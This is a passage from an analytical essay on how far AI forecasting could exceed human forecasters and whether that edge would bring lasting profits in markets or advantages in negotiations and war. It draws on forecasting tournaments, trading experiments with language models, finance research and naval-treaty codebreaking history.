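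To guess at the ceiling, Alexander used a scale on which always answering 50% scores −20, an average person 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then asked how high AI would get if its final lead over people matched one of three known gaps:

- The gap between prediction markets and the simple models in the 2010 study would take AI to 56.
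- Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, beats ordinary superforecasters by a margin that would take AI to 65 if AI beat Samotsvety by as much again.
- Chess programs can now beat top players after giving up more than two pawns. Alexander rounded this to three pawns, about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Three times the gap between Samotsvety and Metaculus's professionals would take AI to about 85.

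He converted these scores into probabilities. For events that will happen but that a prediction market gives a 50% chance, the best possible AI would on average give 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which of the three gaps is the right one to use.

The 54% figure is an average over many questions, and it counts only the events that happen. It does not mean that the AI would say 54% on every question priced at 50%. Suppose a market gives 100 events a 50% chance each. A better, well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to half of them and 30% to the rest, so 35 of the first group happen and 15 of the second. The forecaster's average probability for the 50 events that happened is (35 × 70% + 15 × 30%) / 50 = 58%, which is only 8 points above the market's 50% even though the forecaster disagreed with the market by 20 points on every question.

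In general, if a calibrated forecaster typically differs from a calibrated market price of 50% by *d* (again a root mean square), their average forecast for events that happen is 0.5 + 2*d*². Their Brier score is better than the market's by *d*², as with the two gamblers earlier. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to Alexander's figures.

| Gap used as a guide | Score | Average forecast for events that happen | Typical disagreement with the market | Improvement in Brier score |
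|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and simple models | 56 | 54% | 14 points | 0.02 |
| Samotsvety and superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 17 points | 0.03 |
| Chess programs and top players | 85 | 62% | 24 points | 0.06 |

Even the lowest estimate would therefore give a gambler a large edge. Doubling one's capital takes more than 200 even-money bets with an edge of 4 points on each, but about 17 with an edge of 14 points, as long as other people's trades haven't already moved the price.

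The estimates are very rough. Alexander calls some of the conversions "napkin-math" and says he relied increasingly on AI to do them. He also puts Samotsvety's own score at anywhere from 40 to 50. The estimate of 65 assumes 50, and at 40 the same reasoning gives only 45. Some of his draft readers objected that chess is unusually easy for AI to learn, and he answered that he was using it only to see how far the best people are from perfect play. Even for that purpose, the comparison has a deeper problem, because a chess player can see the whole board and there are no dice, so every shortfall is a lack of skill. An election forecaster's shortfall is partly luck, and chess can't show how large that part is. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters.

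There is more direct evidence that today's forecasts leave out information. The Bridgewater team got better results by blending its AI forecasts with market prices than from either alone, which could not happen if either already used all the available information. In the spring tournament, according to Metaculus, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions but lost by larger margins on many of the others. That suggests that the two groups make different mistakes, and that a good combination might beat both. Teams of two to ten bots also did better than the top bot alone, but larger teams did worse.

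De Neufville, who a year earlier doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks the models can still improve a lot. They sometimes can't open web pages that a person can read, which should be easy to fix. They can also do research that few people would attempt for a single question, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This kind of research fills gaps in knowledge but can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance.

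### When people react to a forecast

Better forecasting can also make the future harder to forecast, because governments and businesses respond to forecasts and adjust to one another's moves. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* contrasts this with weather, where carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain.

Suppose the chance of a food shortage is 80% if a government does nothing and 20% if it buys grain abroad, and the government buys grain whenever the public forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then lowers the chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no published number can be right. The problem goes away if the government's response grows smoothly with the forecast. If the chance of a shortage is 0.8 − 0.6*p* when the forecast is *p*, the forecaster can publish 50% and be correct. An incorrect forecast may also be more useful than a correct one. A forecast of 80%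 gets a very bad Brier score if there is no shortage, but it may have prevented the shortage by prompting the government to buy grain.

Some forecasts are self-fulfilling. If a bank has a 90% chance of failing when its customers expect it to fail and a 5% chance otherwise, a trusted forecaster could publish either number and be right, and the choice would affect whether the bank fails.

The difficulty is sharpest between opponents, where economists call it Oskar Morgenstern's paradox of perfect foresight. If two rivals can each foresee what the other will do, each has a reason to do something else, and the forecasts fail. Suppose a smuggler lands at one of two harbours, and a patrol boat can watch only one. The smuggler prefers the northern harbour and uses it 80% of the time. A patrol that learns this can go north every night and catch the smuggler on 80% of trips, compared with 50% if it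 chose at random. But if the smuggler also gets a forecaster, or just notices the arrests, the best reply is to choose a harbour by tossing a coin. The patrol then catches the smuggler on only 50% of trips, and even a perfect model of the smuggler would get a Brier score no better than 0.25.

This limits how much accuracy can rise in war, bargaining and trading, where people gain by surprising one another. It matters less for elections, where most voters aren't trying to outwit a forecaster. A private forecast can avoid the problem until rivals begin to infer it from its holder's actions.

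### Forecasts for choosing what to do

De Neufville observes that people making decisions need to know what will probably happen, why it is likely, and what would make it more or less likely. That requires conditional forecasts, but even these can mislead. The table shows 200 invented disputes, in some of which a country imposed sanctions.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disputes | 24 wars in 80 (30%) | 8 wars in 20 (40%) |
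| Mild disputes | 1 war in 20 (5%) | 8 wars in 80 (10%) |
| All disputes | 25 wars in 100 (25%) | 16 wars in 100 (16%) |

If seriousness is the only other difference between these disputes, sanctions reduced the risk of war in both serious and mild ones. Yet accurate forecasts would put the chance of war at 25% if the country imposes sanctions and 16% if it doesn't. These figures make sanctions look dangerous only because the country used them mostly in serious disputes. A minister deciding whether to impose sanctions wants a causal forecast, which compares what would happen in the same dispute with and without them.

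Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the AI systems that did badly in its test of conditional forecasts seemed not to fully understand the questions. These experts expect gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

One way to make a causal forecast is to make many conditional ones, as with the serious and mild disputes. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of people. At $8 a forecast, an AI could cover them all for about $8,200. At least one company does something like this, but no studies show how well it works. The method can work only if the listed circumstances include whatever influences both the decision and the outcome, and a government's real reasons for acting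 may be secret.

These forecasts are hard to test because history runs only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the experiment may at least show how much less accurate AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

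### Forecasting AI itself

Skilled forecasters have been less successful at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the early summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, since 5% events do happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found a consistent pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

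One exception is a coding benchmark described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Some forecasters expected scores of around 90% by the end of 2025, but the best models reached only about 80%. The misses are also less independent than a long list suggests, because someone who underestimates how fast models improve will be wrong about mathematics, programming and company revenues at once.

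Forecasting habits that work on other subjects may be partly to blame. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. That is sensible advice for questions about most governments and borders, but it could easily mislead a bot about a fast-changing technology.

People who did foresee the pace of AI have had more trouble predicting politics and culture. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Most of the technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. A laboratory estimating how long it can stay ahead needs to forecast both the technology and how governments will respond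 to it, and nobody has yet shown that any one forecaster, human or machine, is reliably good at both.

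## Does private forecasting skill earn lasting profits in markets?

If market prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would earn anything by finding it out. People would stop trying, and prices would stop reflecting it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices can only partly reflect information that is costly to gather. People who gather it earn their reward from the part that prices leave out.

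In their model, part of a risky asset's return is predictable, and any trader can learn that part by paying a cost *c*. Traders who pay for the forecast buy when it is good, which raises the price, so other traders can infer some of the forecast from the price. They can't infer all of it because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may only reflect short supply. Without this random variation, the price would reveal the whole forecast, and the traders who paid for it would earn nothing from it, as in the no-trade theorem.

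Each trader who pays for the forecast makes it less valuable to the others. The price reveals more of what they know, and fewer uninformed people are left to trade with. Traders keep paying until the forecast leaves them no better off than reading the price for free. At that point, if *a* measures how much traders dislike risk,

variance of the return given only the price / variance given the forecast = *e*^(2*ac*).

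If *ac* is 0.05, someone who knows only the price faces a variance about 10.5% larger than someone who has the forecast. If the cost falls by 90%, the gap shrinks to 1%. Cheaper forecasting therefore makes prices more accurate and reduces the gain from having a private forecast.

Grossman and Stiglitz proved this only for one set of simplifying assumptions. Two of them matter here: anyone can buy the forecast, and each trader is too small to move the price. A laboratory that doesn't sell its model to anyone would violate the first, and a very large fund would violate the second.

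### Two founders and their profits

At a prediction-market conference in 2026, the founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which buys some shares and bets against others so that its returns don't depend on whether the market rises. Alexander identifies the companies as Preseen and FutureSearch. He believes both founders, though he reports no audit of either claim.

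The Kalshi story is more plausible than it sounds. Multiplying money 57,000 times takes about 16 doublings, or one every two weeks. The gambler from the earlier example, who correctly believes 0.65 when the price is $0.50, would need about 240 bets, and Alexander says that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Luck alone is a poor explanation, because a person with no skill who staked everything on fair even-money bets would have to win 16 in a row, a 1 in 65,536 chance. Still, founders who lost their $35 are unlikely to talk about it at a conference, so the stories people hear are probably skewed toward winners.

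Another seven months at the same rate would turn the $2 million into more than $100 billion. When Alexander asked whether this would happen, the founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and others with similar systems were starting to compete with him.

The small size of each opportunity limits profits. Alexander notes that people who find a mispriced market can often put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. If the limit is $3,000, the price is $0.50 and the true chance is 65%, a trader buys 6,000 contracts and makes $900 on average. Making $2 million at that rate takes about 2,200 opportunities, or 73 a week for seven months, which a machine could manage but a person probably couldn't. A trader who already has $2 million still makes only $900 from each opportunity. Another seven months at the same rate would double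 the money instead of multiplying it by 57,000, assuming mispriced markets keep appearing and nobody else gets to them first.

Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, is cautious about the stock-market result. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he says that the company published its stock rankings in August 2025 and that the portfolio looked extremely good ten months later, but he notes that this is evidence about a method that was by then ten months old. Ten months is also a short test. If chance typically moves such a portfolio by 15 percentage points a year, about one unskilled portfolio in thirty would gain 25 points or more in that time. Schwarz also says that FutureSearch's profits swing wildly on prediction markets, where it has made hundreds of trades.

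Schwarz and Alexander also disagree about what human superforecasters could earn. Alexander thinks the best of them probably beat the stock market, and he takes hedge funds' continued attempts to hire them as a hint that they do. Schwarz has talked to several hedge funds and still doesn't know whether hiring superforecasters made the funds any money.

### What Bridgewater's forecaster adds to the price

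Bridgewater has published much better evidence about forecasting, though none about profits. The market price beat its AIA Forecaster on the harder questions, which came from 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology. The team excluded markets that were open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded, and asked for a forecast on five dates while each remaining market was open.

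A blend of the market price and the system's forecast had a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone (lower is better). The best blend gave about two-thirds of the weight to the price and one-third to the system, so a trader who saw the two disagree should have moved only about a third of the way from the price to the forecast. When Alur and colleagues ran the system on 1,750 open markets in August 2025 without showing it the prices, the root-mean-square difference between its forecasts and the prices was 23 percentage points.

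Suppose the price is $0.50, the system's forecast is 71%, and the best estimate, a blend of the two, is about 57%. A trader who uses Kelly's rule with the system's forecast stakes 42% of their capital and loses about 3.4% a bet in the long run. One who uses the rule with the blend stakes 14% and gains about 1% a bet. Both have the same forecaster, but the second knows how much to discount its forecasts, which takes a long record of comparing them with prices.

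Trading costs then take most of the 1% growth per bet. According to *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), Kalshi charges anyone who accepts a price already on offer a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price), which is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. The buying price is also usually 2 to 5 cents above the selling price. If the gap is 4 cents, a contract with a middle price of 50 cents costs 52 cents to buy, or nearly 54 with the fee. The trader's edge falls from 7 cents to just over 3. Growth depends on the square of the edge, so it falls from 1% to about 0.2% per bet.

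A trader can cut the fee by three-quarters by posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it. But the people who accept may know something the trader doesn't, which is the same problem Gita and Hal had.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore these costs and that a trader could not. Their only comparison with prices on unresolved questions covered just 64 markets, which closed within days of the forecast. The system scored 0.100 and the price 0.111 (lower is better), an encouraging difference that could easily be due to chance.

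### Letting models trade

Several groups have let language models place the bets themselves. In the most realistic test, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received market prices and an update on its own positions, and could then search the web and trade. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market.

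All six models lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Another Grok model was up 15.5% in early February but finished down 20%, so it would have looked profitable if the experiment had ended after four weeks.

Trading costs can't be the whole explanation, since Grok 4.1 Fast lost the most but traded the least, with 129 trades to Claude Opus 4.5's 886. It was often wrong, and in the first five weeks only 15% of the positions it held until the outcome was known made money. Across the six models, accuracy on the first purchase in a market strongly predicted the final result, while the amount of research made no visible difference.

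From 9 February the same models also traded on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they could choose any available market instead of working from a fixed list. They lost only 1.1% on average, though one never traded and another traded only 18 times. The latter profited on 71% of its settled positions but still lost 1.85% of its money. For example, someone who buys $1 contracts at 80 cents and wins 71% of the time would lose an average of 9 cents per contract.

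The six models were close to the best commercially available at the time but have since been superseded, and they had only basic tools rather than a forecasting scaffold. The test shows that access to a market was not enough for a strong general-purpose model to make money, but it provides little evidence about Preseen's system or Bridgewater's.

Smaller tests had similar results. Arora and Malpani replayed four past Kalshi events for a cheap, weak model, which lost 2.8%. A program that traded at random lost only 0.1%, mainly because it traded so little, and a simple rule that bought after sharp falls and sold after sharp rises gained 1.7%, nearly all of it on a single Bitcoin market. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models trade American shares and Polymarket contracts for 50 days, and found that the models rated highest by users in a popular chatbot ranking were not the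 best traders. A more positive study of share recommendations, *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), found that models could beat the market, but not reliably when they worked alone, and hardly at all when simply asked in a chat.

An accurate forecast may earn little if the payoff or the forecast itself comes too late. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 90 cents, its true chance of paying out is 95%, and nobody will know the outcome for two years. Buying it has an expected return of less than 3% a year, and the money is tied up throughout. Other opportunities last only minutes. Schwarz describes a hedge fund that tried to judge within five minutes of breaking news whether an event would make the price of Bitcoin swing. A system that took five minutes to research the question would deliver its forecast just as the opportunity closed.

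For reasons like these, Schwarz thinks most of the AI systems that make money on Polymarket do so by collecting the gap between buying and selling prices, exploiting prices that contradict one another, or reacting to news first, rather than by predicting the future better than other people. Trading profits are therefore weak evidence that an AI forecasts well.

### What happens as others catch up

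Ed deHaan and colleagues at Stanford built an "AI analyst" to estimate how much more money fund managers could have made by making full use of public information (Walsh, 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*). The system learned from data for 1980 to 1990 how 170 public variables related to later stock returns. It then went through the portfolios of about 3,300 American funds from 1990 to 2020. Once a quarter, it replaced some shares with similar ones that it predicted would do better, keeping each fund's risk about the same.

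The real managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst added $17.1 million to that, and it beat 93% of the managers over the thirty years. It relied mostly on simple facts, such as a company's size and how heavily its shares traded, but combined them in complicated ways. The researchers think human managers missed these gains because processing so much public data used to be expensive. That fits Grossman and Stiglitz's model, in which the reward for information matches the cost of getting it.

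The experiment in effect gave one investor a modern analyst in 1990, when nobody else had one. It also didn't let other investors react to the system's trades. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, says much of the advantage would go away if every investor used the tool.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) may have observed this in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* They gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after its training data ended, and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price. For overnight news, a portfolio based on its answers would have gained in the initial price reaction on 93% of days. Nobody could have earned that return, because prices had moved before anyone could trade. But prices kept moving in the same direction for another day or two, especially after bad news and for small companies. Buying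 shares on good news and betting against them on bad news earned 0.34% a day before costs.

Trading costs could eliminate even a return that large. A trader who replaces the whole portfolio every day makes four trades: buying and then selling one set of shares, and short-selling and then buying back another. A cost of 0.085% per trade would use up the gain. Small companies' shares are expensive to trade, and Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as professional market-makers, could exploit the pattern.

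They also found that the pattern faded. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the safe interest rate, divided by how much that return varies.

| Period | Annualised Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that the decline happened because investors were adopting language models and correcting the prices, though they call the evidence suggestive. The evidence is weaker still for the early part of the decline, because the largest drop came before most investors could have used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. The figure for 2021 is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about 2, because it covers a single quarter. The later declines fit the explanation better, and Lopez-Lira has since said that the basic strategy has probably stopped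 working, according to i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*.

The best measurement of how a forecasting edge shrinks predates language models. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 characteristics of shares that academic studies had found to predict returns. For each characteristic, they followed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month during the years the original studies covered. Compared with that average, they earned 26% less between the end of those years and publication, and 58% less after publication.

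Some of the original findings must have been flukes, which disappear in new data whether or not anyone reads the study. McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percentage points of the drop in returns as the most that flukes could explain, and attribute at least the other 32 to investors who read the research and traded on it. Returns fell less where shares were hard to trade or their prices moved unpredictably. About two-fifths of the original return remained over an average of 13 years after publication.

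Published trading rules, which stay the same and which anyone can copy, are only an analogy for AI forecasting, because a private forecaster makes new predictions every day and its owner publishes nothing. The analogy fits best when many traders get the same model at once, which can also lead them all to make the same mistakes.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested the effect of competition more directly by having language models trade against one another in thousands of small experimental markets. Each market had three traders, each with private clues about the answer. A trader made more money if it scored higher on a general index of AI capability, and less if the traders in its market scored higher on average. A better model thus raises its owner's profits, but those profits fall when rivals get it too.

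Funds that use AI seem to earn more for now. Galanis cites Sheng and colleagues, who found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4% a year more than others, after adjusting for risk. Zhang (2024), in *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?*, found that mutual funds that hired more AI staff also did better, by picking better shares rather than by timing the market. Well-run funds may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not explain the whole difference. If it does, an extra 3% a year would bring a $10 billion fund $300 million a year. But the fund would need about 23 years to double in size relative to its rivals, and only if they went without AI all that time.

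### A very large fund, or a laboratory that trades

This is an ordinary edge that shrinks as others acquire it. A very large fund could use it in more markets, but could not trade much more on it in any one market. Suppose a contract costs $0.50, its true chance of paying out is 65%, and the price rises by 1 cent for every 10,000 contracts that informed traders buy. These traders all pay the resulting price, and each buys the amount that is best for it given what the others buy. The table shows the results when one, two or ten traders have the same forecast.

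| Traders with the forecast | Price after they buy | Average profit for each | Average profit for all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.575 | $5,625 | $5,625 |
| 2 | $0.600 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $0.636 | $186 | $1,860 |

A lone trader stops at 75,000 contracts, which cost about $43,000, because buying more would raise the price of the whole purchase by more than the extra contracts are worth. A fund with $10 billion therefore earns the same amount here as one with $50,000.

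The large fund has to look for deeper markets, such as currencies and government bonds, where more people are already forecasting. In a market a thousand times deeper, an edge of 1 cent instead of 15 would earn a lone trader about $25,000. Making $10 billion a year would take 400,000 such bets, more than a thousand a day. These invented numbers illustrate a real trade-off, since profit grows in proportion to the depth of the market and to the square of the edge.

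An AI laboratory that traded on its own unreleased models could use forecasts its competitors lacked, unlike a fund that rents the same model as everyone else. Nobody seems to have studied this case, so this analysis extrapolates from the others. While the laboratory kept a better model to itself, it would be in the top row of the table, where total trading profits are three times as high as with ten competitors. It would give up the income from selling the model, and whether trading would earn more would depend on how many pricing mistakes the model could find that existing traders could not.

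The laboratory's edge also need not fade as it did in McLean and Pontiff's study, where investors learned fixed rules and reduced the profits by trading on them. A laboratory that always had the next model months before its rivals could exploit new mistakes as they corrected the old ones, so its profits might last as long as its lead. If it beat the market by 25% every year, as FutureSearch's portfolio was reportedly doing, its capital would grow about ninefold relative to the market in ten years. A small portfolio might manage that, but a very large one would reach the limits in the table long before then, unless the model's edge in deep markets was much larger than public tests have found.

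Those tests can't rule this out, because they mostly cover public models and methods that someone was willing to publish. Schwarz doubts outsiders would notice even a real breakthrough. He says that if the fund that traded Bitcoin in the 300 seconds after breaking news had been making large profits, nobody could have told from the price of Bitcoin.

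## Does foreknowledge win negotiations and wars?

Negotiators and generals most need to foresee what a particular opponent will accept or do next, whereas a trader with a better forecast can profit without learning who is on the other side of the deal.

Imagine a buyer who values a plot of land at 100. The seller has a floor, the lowest price they would accept, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. The buyer makes one final offer. A higher offer is more likely to succeed but leaves the buyer with less, and for an offer *p* in that range the buyer's average gain is

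(100 − *p*)(*p* − 40) / 40.

This is highest at an offer of 70. Three-quarters of sellers accept it, so the buyer gains 22.5 on average and the seller 11.25.

A buyer who can foresee the seller's exact floor offers that price. Every deal closes, the buyer gains 40 on average, and the seller gains nothing. Even a crude forecast helps. If the buyer learns only whether the floor is above or below 60, the best offer is 80 when it is above and 60 when it is below. Every seller accepts, and the buyer gains 30 on average.

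| What they know | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Deals that close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows only the range | 22.5 | 11.25 | 75% |
| Buyer knows if the floor is above or below 60 | 30 | 10 | 100% |
| Buyer knows the floor exactly | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Both know each other's limits and split the gain | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Foreknowledge makes the bargaining more efficient here, because a buyer without it loses a quarter of the deals that would have benefited both sides. But a buyer who has it takes all of the extra gain and some or all of the seller's share too. This advantage depends on being the only one with a forecaster. If both sides have one and split the gain evenly, the buyer does slightly worse than if neither had one (last row).

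The buyer also benefits from making the final offer. If the seller names the final price and knows that the land is worth 100 to the buyer, the seller asks for 100 and the buyer gains nothing from the forecast. A seller can also exploit the buyer's foresight by giving an agent irrevocable orders to refuse anything below 95. A buyer who foresees the refusal does best to pay 95, but without that foresight the buyer offers 70, the agent refuses, and neither side gains anything.

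### Reading the other side's telegrams

Nobody seems to have tested an AI forecaster in a real negotiation between states, so the nearest evidence comes from codebreaking. This comparison overstates how much a forecaster would know, because a forecaster has to guess the other side's instructions, which a codebreaker can read.

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the United States, Britain and Japan negotiated limits on their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan wanted 70% of American strength, and the Americans offered 60%. Meanwhile the "Black Chamber", an American codebreaking bureau led by Herbert Yardley, was reading Japan's telegrams. According to the U.S. Army, Yardley's team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months and learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept. The Americans held out for 60% and got it. A history from the NSA, the American signals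 intelligence agency, concludes that the United States out-negotiated Japan.

Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, is more cautious. Naval officers on both sides thought that the difference between 60% and 70% might decide whether Japan could hold off the American navy in a war. But Japan might have given way even without the codebreaking, because Britain and the United States both demanded the same ratio and had strong bargaining positions. *The New York Times* had also guessed how far Japan would retreat, so the codebreakers' lead over an ordinary newspaper reader may have been small.

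The Americans did not clearly come out ahead either. Japan was the weakest of the three naval powers and would have fallen further behind in a shipbuilding race, and it scrapped far fewer ships than the others. Yardley's bureau could find out what Japan would accept, but not that the United States would later decline to pay for all the ships the treaty allowed. The real ratio between the American, British and Japanese navies then slid from 5-5-3 almost to 4-5-3.

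Britain had better codebreakers, who could read the main American and Japanese codes at two later conferences. The first, at Geneva in 1927, collapsed anyway because the three countries wanted incompatible things. In the land example, a seller's floor of 110 would also prevent a deal, and a forecaster could at most save the buyer a wasted trip.

At the second conference, in London in 1930, foreknowledge was more useful. The Americans had wanted 21 heavy cruisers and were prepared to settle for 18, while Japan wanted 70% of whatever the Americans had. Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, could read what each delegation reported home. He secretly suggested to the Japanese that the Americans might accept 18 cruisers but delay building three of them. Japan would then have nearly 70% in practice for as long as the treaty ran, while the Americans kept the 60% ratio on paper. Both sides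 agreed, and the Americans never suspected where the idea came from. Ferris thinks Craigie might have managed this without the codebreakers, but with much more difficulty.

The same intelligence also misled the British. They discovered that a French diplomat in Tokyo was encouraging Japan to take positions that might make the conference fail, and they feared a Franco-Japanese alliance against the treaty. But the diplomat was acting without his government's approval, and the Japanese foreign minister held him in some contempt. The British also learned that Japan's navy was trying to block the deal, so they and the Americans pressed the Japanese government to overrule the navy. The foreign minister was already working on that, and the pressure only irritated the people who were trying to help.

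The British couldn't use some of what they knew. They could see that Japan's government was desperately worried about money, but open threats would have antagonised it, and British and American bankers wanted Japan's finances to stay sound. Other facts weren't in the telegrams. Even the Japanese diplomats didn't know, for example, that Japan's heavy cruisers were about a third heavier than its navy admitted.

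AI might find out things that no codebreaker could. In 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, kept his opening proposal out of the telegrams, and the British had to improvise a reply. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, suggest that keeping plans out of messages may not keep them secret from AI. They distinguish technological secrets, such as how to build a weapon, from "social secrets", such as what ministers said about their war plans. In an extreme case, they think, AI might infer roughly what ministers said in private, without spying or leaks. A system that could do this reliably would put its owner in the third row of the table in every negotiation. Pruet and colleagues present such inference as a possibility and report no test of it.

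### An opponent who tosses a coin

In war, as with the smuggler and the patrol boat, each side has good reason to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can march through either a northern or a southern pass, and the defender has only one army to guard them. The table shows the attacker's chance of breaking through.

| | Army guards the north | Army guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 20% | 80% |
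| Attack in the south | 60% | 20% |

If the defender always guards the north, which is the more dangerous pass to leave undefended, the attacker goes south and wins 60% of the time. The defender does better to choose at random, guarding the north 60% of the time and the south 40%, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. An attack in the north then succeeds 44% of the time (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80%), and so does an attack in the south (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%). Even a forecaster that knows these odds perfectly doesn't help the attacker, because both passes are equally good.

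A scout would be more useful to the attacker than a forecaster. An attacker who sees where the army is before marching can take the other pass, and wins 68% of the time against a defender who is still randomising. A defender who knows about the scout would stop randomising and always guard the north, which lowers the figure to 60%. Foresight helps the defender even more. A defender who always knows where the attack will come can hold the attacker to 20% at either pass.

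Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the logic of mixed strategies to argue that even a perfect intelligence would often lose. The essay is about AI that could surpass people at strategy in general, so the limits it describes should apply at least as much to a system that only forecasts. In one of its examples, Germany conquered France in 1940 after deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If the Allied generals had realised sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AI might have identified the German plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed.

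Weisiger adds several obstacles unrelated to prediction. Modern firepower makes it dangerous to gather troops in one place, and a well-prepared defender can give up territory to gain time, so an attacker takes heavy losses even on the best route through the defences. Opponents also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and plain netting against drones. A country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack on its core interests however well its enemy plans. Military superiority also did not let the United States impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq.

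These are good reasons to doubt that foresight would bring easy victories over a strong opponent, but a side that often loses battles can still win most of its wars. In the two-pass game, a scout raises the attacker's chance of winning a battle from 44% to 60%. If a war consists of nine independent battles, and whoever wins most of them wins the war, the attacker's chance of winning the war rises from 36% to 73%. Real battles are less independent, since a single defeat can destroy the army that would have fought the next.

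Opponents may also be less random than they think. A general who chooses by instinct probably follows habits that a good enough model could find. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, worries that enemies will find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations". Generals could easily avoid such patterns by tossing a coin, but few would want to explain to a parliament that they had positioned the army that way.

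### Traps that only one side can see

Randomising protects a defender only against the moves the defender has thought of. If there is a third way through the mountains that the defender believes is impassable, tossing a coin between the two passes offers no protection against an attack there. Pruet and colleagues develop a version of this worry. They define a planner's horizon as the number of decisions ahead it can reliably work out the consequences, and a trap as a move that looks attractive at first and turns out badly only several decisions later.

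Pruet and colleagues expect that more computing power could bring sudden jumps in what a military can do, because planning a few more moves ahead can reveal a trap. For example, a retreating army leaves a bridge undefended. Its pursuers cross the bridge, take a town and bring their supplies forward. The retreating army then floods the valley behind them and surrounds them. A commander who can plan three moves ahead sees only the captured town and crosses the bridge, while one who can plan five moves ahead stays away. Improving from one move to three would not save the pursuing army, but improving from three to five would. Once one side can plan far enough ahead to see through a typical trap and the other can't, the first can set traps that the second can't avoid.

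A long plan also needs many correct predictions in a row. If a planner predicts each of the enemy's replies correctly 80% of the time, a plan that depends on five of them works only 33% of the time. At 95% accuracy, it works 77% of the time. So how far ahead AI can usefully plan in war depends on how accurate its conditional forecasts can become, which nobody yet knows.

Pruet and colleagues point out that unreliable traps may still be worth setting if they gain a lot when they work and lose little when they fail. For example, a trap that gains 50 one time in three and loses 10 otherwise gains 10 on average. A side that knows it can't plan as far ahead as its opponent can protect itself by distrusting apparent gifts and keeping troops in reserve, but it will then miss some real opportunities.

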